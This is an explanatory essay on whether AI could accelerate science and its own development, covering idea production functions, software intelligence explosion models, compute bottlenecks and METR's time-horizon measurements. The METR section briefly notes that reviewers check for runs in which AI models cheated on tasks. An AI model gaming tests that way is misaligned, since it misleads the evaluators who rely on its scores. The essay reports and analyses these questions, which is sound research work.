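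The leading AI companies use only part of the world's AI chips, and they need those chips for other work too. A company that could spare 1 per cent of the total would start with 1,000 AI researchers at 150 chips each. That would add 1.4 years to the wait at the fastest rate and 2.9 years at the slowest. But the number of AI researchers can also jump when a company changes its priorities. Genewein and colleagues think that a twentyfold increase in the AIs working on a subject might take hours if the company took chips from other uses, or weeks if it installed new ones.

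These estimates can be wrong by a large factor without changing the answer much. If the starting number is ten times too high, the date is 0.7 years later with 25-fold annual growth and 1.4 years later with 5-fold growth. The date would change more if each expert were extremely expensive to run. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if spending on chips stopped growing, cheaper hardware and better software would still cut the cost of a fixed task about fourfold a year. A task that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. An expert that cost $1 billion a year to run would at first be little more than a demonstration, and a large population of such experts would take most of a decade to become affordable.

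### From effort to progress

Having as many AI researchers as human ones would not double the speed of science. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the effect with an idea production function, an equation that economists use to relate research to technological progress:

growth rate of technology = a × S^λ × A^−β

- S is research effort, the number of researchers or their AI equivalents.
- A is the level of technology, which economists usually infer from how much an economy produces with a given amount of labour and capital.
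- a is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.
- λ (lambda) sets how much extra researchers add. At 1, twice as many make progress twice as fast. Below 1 they make less difference, mostly because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) sets how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

MacAskill and Moorhouse take their values from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who assumed a λ of 0.75 and then estimated a β of 2.4 for the years 1930 to 2015. With these values, 100 times the effort raises the speed of progress by a factor of 100^0.75, or about 30. If AIs doubled total research effort, science would progress 1.7 times as fast. Losing either the AIs or the people would then slow it by about 40 per cent.

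The term with β makes fast progress hard to sustain. Each time the level of technology doubles, the same researchers make progress at less than a fifth of the previous rate, because 2^−2.4 is about 0.19. Maintaining that rate takes about nine times as many researchers. Bloom and his colleagues found that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate.

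For a century of progress in a decade, research has to go ten times as fast for ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much effort that takes in three steps:

1. In normal times, 4 per cent more researchers each year produce technological growth of 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year.
2. Raising that to 12.5 per cent at once takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the effort.
3. Ideas now become harder to find ten times as quickly, so effort must grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4. Over ten years that is a further factor of 1.4^10, or about 29.

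The product is about 620, which MacAskill and Moorhouse round to 600. It nearly doubles if the 40 per cent compounds continuously rather than once a year, and they use 1,000 later in the paper. Either requirement is small compared with the growth they expect in AI. Even if effort grows only fivefold a year, it rises ten-million-fold in a decade, which they calculate is enough for roughly three centuries of progress.

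That calculation extrapolates the equation from a twentyfold increase in researchers to a ten-million-fold increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Philip Trammell with an alternative in which growth depends on the logarithm of effort. In this version, a growing research force first takes on the work it can divide up, until only experiments that must be run one after another remain. Before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find, ten million times the effort makes research almost 180,000 times as fast in the original equation but only about 13 times as fast in the alternative. Even twenty times today's effort makes it about 9.5 times as fast in the original and only about 3.2 times as fast in the alternative. Past data are a weak guide to which version is right, because the effect of duplicated work is hard to separate from that of ideas becoming harder to find. MacAskill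 and Moorhouse acknowledge this difficulty and concede that under the logarithmic version, a century of progress in a decade is no longer clearly achievable.

### Experiments, equipment and weak links

The equation so far counts only thinking, but scientists also need laboratories, people to work in them and time for experiments to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by splitting research effort, S, into thinking, C, and physical labour and equipment, P, so that S = C^0.7 × P^0.3. The 0.7 is the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If P stays the same, a tenfold increase in speed takes about 80 times as much thinking instead of 21.5. To be safe, they then require a 10,000-fold increase over the decade, and they still expect AI to exceed it.

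However, this formula lets thinking replace equipment without limit. Under it, a laboratory with a single microscope could produce any amount of biology if its staff thought hard enough about what to look at. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) takes the opposite view, comparing production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers invert matrices very fast, he notes, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. By definition, an expert-level AI researcher could make that decision, which would remove this weak link, but the experiments would still have to be run.

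*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) turns this idea into a model of the economy. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is 0.3 and put all the mental work in the economy at a third of GDP. With these values, machines that were infinitely productive at all mental work would raise GDP by only 18 per cent.

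Applying their formula to a laboratory shows how much depends on σ. Thinking makes up 70 per cent of research costs in MacAskill and Moorhouse's version, so infinite thinking with the same equipment would have these effects:

| σ | Research effort rises to | Speed of progress, with λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.75 | 37 times | 15 times |
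| 1 | no limit | no limit |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula corresponds to a σ of 1, the lowest value at which the bottleneck disappears. With a σ of 0.3 or 0.5, no amount of thinking would produce a century of progress in a decade unless equipment increased too. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 describes whole industries over decades, and the right value for research could be quite different. It probably varies by field, since a mathematician needs almost no equipment and a particle physicist can do little without an accelerator.

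Weak links can also affect the order of the stages. If people still did all the practical work in laboratories, losing the people would stop experimental science, while losing the AIs would only slow it. AI could then do far more of the world's scientific thinking than people do and still fail Cotra's test of parity in experimental fields.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, among other replies, that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance by a century even if particle physics stood still. This is a good argument about the number of discoveries, but a weaker one about technology in the economist's sense, because a field that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did. They acknowledge this problem in a footnote.

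MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect abundant thinking to make each experiment more valuable. If laboratory time were the scarce input, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. AIs could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and direct people, and later robots, to run more experiments in parallel. Better planning could mean that fewer trials fail, though it can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. With more laboratories and robots, P would no longer be fixed, which is the most direct answer to Jones. But these take time to build, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that extra research effort may take a few years to produce technological progress.

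In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, machines improve and take over more tasks, including research tasks. If automation continues as it has across private business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere instead improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, objects that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow, and predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

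A more basic difficulty is that in Jones and Tonetti's model, ideas are made from the same goods as everything else, so a single process automates both research and the rest of the economy. The model therefore can't represent the case MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind, in which AI has taken over research while most other work is unchanged. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks that weak links explain most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers. History supports the economists. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), observes that computing power has grown 100-million-fold without a matching rise in productivity, although for most of that time computers could not do the work of a researcher.

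Some skills may also be hard to learn away from real work. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AIs will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, at the pace of those organisations. Cotra asks whether skills learned from games, code and simulations might carry over to this work, and Narayanan agrees that this would be strong evidence against a speed limit. If the skills don't carry over, ten million copies would do the work of ten million researchers only in fields that AIs can practise on a computer.

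### Getting copies to work together

Ten million AIs also have to divide up their work. Genewein and colleagues discuss two pathways from AGI to superintelligence that could work without a self-improvement loop. One is scaling up to larger models, more data and more computing power. Running more copies doesn't make each copy smarter, but Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each working many times faster, would amount to superintelligence. This conclusion is less obvious under their definition of AGI, which requires only the ability of a median person. Ten million people of median ability could not replace the world's scientists, so the copies would have to be experts or the models would have to improve.

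Improving AI models by scaling may be harder than it was. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade, though simulations and model-generated text might replace it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on electrical power. Genewein and colleagues are mainly uncertain whether the supply of money, chips and energy can keep growing for long enough.

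The other pathway is coordination. A research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, and a group of AIs might do the same. One AI could direct the rest, and the group would need fewer layers of management than a human organisation because the director could in effect talk to every member at once. Or the AIs could trade tasks in a market, using prices to identify where work is most valuable. In either arrangement, AIs would have some advantages over people because they can copy their memories exactly and share what they learn almost immediately.

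Genewein and colleagues also list reasons a group might gain less than its size suggests. As the group grows, communication takes up more of its computing power. A mistaken or malicious member can mislead others, who pass the error on. Human groups benefit from having members who know different things, but today's AI specialists are often the same general model with different instructions. Most of their gain therefore comes from doing many things at once. How much a group of near-identical copies can achieve beyond working in parallel is an open question.

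Such problems would lower λ in the idea production function. If a million copies of one model tend to have the same idea, they will duplicate one another's work more than a million different people would. With a λ of 0.5, 100 times the effort makes research only 10 times as fast. But λ could also be higher for AIs than for people. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers is really a decline in average ability, because the most talented people tend to enter research first. The millionth copy of a model is as good as the first, so AIs would avoid that half of the loss.

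## Models and measurements of the feedback loop in AI research

In the estimates so far, human engineers made AI cheaper to run each year while manufacturers supplied more chips. If AIs take over the engineering, every improvement in software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who can look for the next improvement. This loop could accelerate progress, or it could fade as improvements become harder to find. Forecasters call it a "software intelligence explosion" if better software keeps accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips.

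### The condition for acceleration

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model to show how AI software progress could slow down or speed up. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the ideas in two papers double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling requires 6 papers and the one after that requires 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If the later doublings require only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and continuing the series gives infinitely many doublings within 8 months. Ideas become harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up as long as each doubling requires less than twice as many papers as the one before, because twice as many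 researchers are writing them.

The idea production function gives the same result in a more general form. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and S the research effort that goes into improving it, so that A grows at a rate of a × S^λ × A^−β. On fixed chips, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, so S^λ becomes a constant times A^λ:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. Economists write the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. The table shows the resulting doubling times when λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months.

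| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10 years |

With a β of 0.4, all the doublings after the tenth would happen within a year of it, so the equation must stop holding at some point. If β is 0.8, the feedback loop weakens over time, but efficiency still grows a thousandfold in a decade.

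One of Thorstad's arguments against an explosion is that good ideas become harder to find. The equation already includes this effect through β, so the argument succeeds only if β is larger than λ. For the economy as a whole, β seems to be much larger. With the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse take from Bloom and his colleagues (λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4), r is 0.31 and each doubling of technology would take about three times as long as the last. An explosion therefore requires AI software to be unusually easy to improve.

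### Estimates of r from past progress

When research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If software efficiency doubles three times while the number of researchers doubles twice, r is 1.5. This makes it possible to estimate r from the work of human researchers, before any AI can replace them.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this simple ratio with more careful statistical methods. One of its test cases is Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers and engineers have updated frequently since 2013. Newer versions need less computation to play equally well, which gives a measure of efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the first paper's result and several others, including two from *The software intelligence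 explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill). The table adds the figures that Eth and Davidson cite from Epoch AI.

| Field | Source | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | Epoch AI, in Eth and Davidson | 1.1 | not given |
| Image recognition | Epoch AI, in Eth and Davidson | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Image recognition | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
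| Training language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Running language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one of these ranges lies entirely on one side of 1. Tadepalli's estimate comes closest to measuring what the loop depends on, because the number of automated researchers depends on the cost of running models, not of training them. He mainly uses the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after removing the effect of better chips. Combined with three older estimates, these prices suggest efficiency grows by a factor of 2.51 a year. Research staff at the leading companies grows by a factor of about 2.36 a year, so his estimate is ln 2.51 ÷ ln 2.36, or 1.07.

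Small changes in such inputs can move r across the threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of how much more efficient language models become each year. An older estimate for training is a factor of 3, while Anson Ho's estimate for all software improvements together, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is a factor of 10. If research inputs triple each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, r is 1 with the older estimate and 2.1 with Ho's.

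Deciding whose effort to count is also hard. Erdil and colleagues note that for a chess program, one could count the people working on the best programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count usually grows faster, which gives a lower estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill object that counting only a company's own staff leaves out the academic research the company uses. More seriously, Erdil and colleagues report that in practice no measure of effort may explain past progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. In such cases the data are too weak to show that researchers cause progress, let alone to estimate r.

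Another difficulty is that computing power grew throughout these periods. More chips allow more experiments, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may be due to the chips. Eth and Davidson first put r for AI software at between 1 and 4, counting gains in ability as well as efficiency. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips.

### A simulation of the explosion

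An r above 1 means that progress would accelerate at first, but not how much progress there would be before it slowed down. Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation starts when a company has ASARA by their demanding definition, so its AIs do 900 times as much thinking as its human researchers did. They assume that the number of chips stays constant and that nobody pauses the work to check its safety. Software then doubles repeatedly, and each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1 and more if r is below 1. Because software can't improve forever, r falls by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at a limit.

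Each run of the simulation draws its own values for four inputs:

- The initial speed-up in software progress is between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Other estimates that Davidson and Houlden collected for AI of about this kind ranged from 5 to 28.
- The starting value of r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten.
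- Doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the pace of progress between 0.15 and 0.6 times, with a median of 0.3.

The table shows the share of runs in which progress that would take at least three or ten years at recent rates happens in less time.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year results to 60 and 20 per cent. They count a year of progress as the combined gains from chips and software, and assume that each has provided half. Three years of progress with chips fixed therefore requires six years' worth of software progress.

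The feedback loop has surprisingly little effect on the one-year results. If software progress jumped to six times its recent pace and stayed there, one year would bring three years of overall progress. About 60 per cent of the runs start with a speed-up at least that large. Ten years of progress in one would require a twentyfold speed-up, and about 17 per cent of the runs start with at least that. These shares almost match the simulation's results, so the runs in which progress accelerates seem roughly to offset those in which it slows. The loop matters more over four months. At a constant pace, only about 21 per cent of the runs would produce three years of progress in that time, and none would produce ten.

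Davidson and Houlden reach their median r of 1.2 by adjusting an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They double it because better training methods also make AI more capable, then raise it to about 4 to account for improvements made after training. They lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer pick the easy discoveries that come with larger computers, and finally to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030. The doubling is a compromise between a factor of 1.7, estimated from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, estimated from studies of human productivity. With the other steps unchanged, those factors would give a final r of about 1.0 and 1.5, respectively.

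The distance to the limit is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 computations and suppose that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28. Matching human learning efficiency would then be a gain of four orders of magnitude, which they widen to between two and six. They add another four to ten because an AI could learn from much more and better data than a person, and because the brain evolved under physical constraints that software doesn't share. The largest past gain they cite is two orders of magnitude in three years, in the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2. They say their figures involve a fair amount of guesswork.

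The simulation probably understates extreme results in both directions, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge, because it assumes smooth trends. It leaves out both a radically new kind of AI and the possibility that current methods stop working soon after full automation. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, doubted that a software explosion could last for more than one order of magnitude, which is about how much chips and software together have recently added to effective compute each year. Even the nearest limit in the simulation is six orders of magnitude away.

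But the two sides are closer on how long progress would keep accelerating. At the median settings, r falls from 1.2 to below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, or just under two of the eleven orders of magnitude. Beyond that point progress slows, although it may still be very fast. Davidson and Houlden also assume that limited computation never puts a hard ceiling on what more thinking can achieve in research. Skeptics dispute this assumption more than any other.

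### Research without more chips

An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. If the number of researchers grows a millionfold while the supply of chips stays fixed, each researcher has far less compute for experiments. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's version of this objection, that acceleration "could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute" if research needs both researchers and compute.

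The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between thinking and computation. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive a separate condition for each case. In the table, γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of computation in research.

| σ | Effect of fixed chips | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Thinking can replace computation | λ > β |
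| Exactly 1 | Extra thinking helps less, but without limit | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| Below 1 | Chips put a ceiling on research effort | β < 0 |

With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, progress accelerates if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and γ is 0.5, the left-hand side falls to 0.3 and progress fades. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu point out that if ideas did become easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

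A ceiling could still be high. Davidson calculates that with a σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If thinking and computation have equal weight, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a ceiling of about 32 times for the same σ, but only 2 times for a σ of 0.5. A hard bottleneck on chips could therefore prevent a runaway loop but still allow a very large speed-up, or it could allow almost none.

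Whitfill and Wu try to estimate σ from how much computation AI companies use per employee. Computation has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so a company that can easily substitute computation for researchers should use far more of it per employee. Their data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research computation equally, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that companies use 2.58 per cent more computation per employee when its price relative to wages falls by 1 per cent.

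They then assumed that what matters is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate of σ was then −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all. The results conflict because the largest models grew along with the supply of chips. A company with a hundred times as much computation per researcher can try many more small ideas, but if its largest model is also a hundred times bigger, it can run no more full-size experiments than before.

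The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computation used for training. A different constant ratio would not affect σ. But a constant ratio implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, so they admit that their second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent.

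Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around the shortage of computing power. Better software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. A huge workforce could catch mistakes before experiments start and stop experiments as soon as their results are clear. It could also work on improvements that need little computation, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

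These replies are weaker if the most valuable ideas work only at large scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) discusses whether better algorithms alone could produce rapid gains. He says his team at the University of Chicago found that the improvements that help most at scale tend to take the most computation to find and check. Another team, led by Hans Gundlach, retrained older models with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that Gundlach's team could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale and a factor of about 2.6 from everything else. If future progress is similar, AIs with a fixed stock of chips could run out of improvements that work at the scale those chips allow.

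Training takes time as well as chips. If each new generation of AI takes months to train, progress can't keep accelerating unless training gets shorter. Eth and Davidson suggest using gains in training efficiency partly to shorten training and partly to improve the model. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could cut a training run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, the results barely changed, though they assumed that developers could shorten training whenever progress sped up.

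The best evidence on chips would come from experiments inside AI companies, which Ho and Whitfill call for. A company could randomly give some research teams more staff and others more computation, then compare their progress. This would separate the effects of the two inputs, which have grown together in the historical data, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of the extra staff. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both. Their guesses would be much weaker evidence than an experiment, but they could at least rule out extreme values of σ.

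### Acceleration before full automation

The standard equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough poor researchers can always replace a good one. Tadepalli objects that the equation implies some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into tasks. AIs' capability determines what share of the tasks they can do, and their efficiency determines how much they get done on those tasks.

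In this model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Each has its own r, and both must be above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, much as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. If only capability improves, the AIs can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to be shared across all of it.

Tadepalli estimates the r for capability from METR's measurements of time horizons, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. These horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. After removing the share of this progress that comes from more computing power, he gets an r of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The tests may represent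 real research poorly, since long projects involve choices that separate tasks leave out.

Both values of r are above 1 in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulated cases. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on noisy data from different periods. The model also leaves out computation for experiments, so it can't be used to answer the objection about chips. His firmer finding is that efficiency has the lower r in 80 per cent of cases, which makes it the more likely obstacle.

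In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate even though AI never does all the research, as long as the human share of the work shrinks quickly enough to keep raising Thorstad's limit. A self-improvement loop could therefore begin before AI matches experts at every part of AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues also study partial automation and ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On their figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. To keep the loop going without more staff or chips, those 7 points would have to roughly triple research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

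For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. The engineers probably overestimated the benefit, and faster engineering doesn't speed up all of research by the same amount. The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, the threshold would be about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would be enough. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

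An acceleration could also stop early if AI improves only part of the software. Suppose two processes each use half of the computation needed to train a model. If AI makes one of them infinitely efficient but can't improve the other, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such short-lived accelerations, or "growth spurts", especially in work that a computer can check easily.

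For similar reasons, they think an acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AIs might become much better at writing efficient code and proving theorems, which would help them improve their own software, while improving slowly at work that takes judgement or real-world data.

### Chip design and chip production

The stock of chips is unlikely to stay fixed, so two more feedback loops could add to the one in software. AIs could design better chips, which would run more AIs. They could also help increase chip production, first by earning money for their developers to spend on chips and later by running factories, power plants and mines.

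Past returns to chip research look high. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that the price of computation halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For the graphics processors that run most AI, it halved about five times per doubling of spending between 2006 and 2022. They caution that these figures may be too high, but r would exceed 1 even if they were much lower. This loop is slower, however, because new chips can't help with research until they are manufactured.

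Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek show in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) that feedback loops too weak to accelerate growth separately can do so together. According to Cunningham's collection of definitions, they model research as a network of sectors in which discoveries in one field speed up others, and add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more inputs. Growth accelerates if the combined loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

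In a simple case with two sectors, software and chips, a 1 per cent improvement in either sector might raise its own yearly gain by 0.7 per cent and the other's by 0.4 per cent. Either sector's growth would slow without the other, because its yearly gain would rise by only 0.7 per cent for each 1 per cent improvement in its level. But if both improve by 1 per cent, each sector's yearly gain rises by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 per cent, so growth accelerates. In larger networks, Cunningham and colleagues explain, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the table of such effects is above 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which a joint improvement in all sectors feeds back on itself.

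This also addresses the objection about experiments, because new chips can run them. Cunningham and colleagues think the economic loop is clearly already at work inside AI companies, which buy more chips as better models bring in more revenue. But investors still provide most of the money, so spending depends on their expectations as well as on what the models earn. Data centres also take time to build and can meet local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

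The relative strength of the loops affects the order of the stages. If the software loop can accelerate on existing chips, strong self-improvement could begin while AI is expert at little besides AI research. If that loop fades quickly, as Erdil and Barnett expect (*Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D*), sustained acceleration would have to come more slowly, through chips, factories and the wider economy. AI would then need to be good at a much broader range of work first, and it might well out-produce human researchers before its own progress accelerated.

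## Tests of AI against human experts

In programming and optimisation, where a computer can check the result, the best AI models usually do at least as well as the skilled people who took the same tests. The models still fall short of a professional standard on research that a person has to judge.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the evaluator finds the length of task that an AI completes half the time:

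1. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI with suitable tools attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the AI cheated, and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

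In METR's original method, the curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, α reflects the AI's ability and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). If t is in minutes, α is 3 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2^5 = 32 minutes. The same AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about six and a half minutes.

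The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long an AI can work alone. AIs are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task knowing nothing about the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

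### METR's results of November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models later reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. That is slightly slower than the reported trend, but it is only a rough check because the 1-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks.

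On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had attempted them. Models were also improving at work that is hard to score, but from a lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of such work. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing evaluations is part of the daily work of AI research, so the first result is directly relevant to whether AI could take over that research.

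The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But if the testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a measured horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

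The growth rate could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers. Their quick times would make those tasks look too short, so recent models' horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) argue in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. They reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's earlier set of 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AIs. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. The finding mostly affects how to interpret the horizons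 of older models such as GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

### Why measurement is getting harder

A test can measure a horizon accurately only if it includes enough tasks that the AI fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. A month later, that was already too few to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

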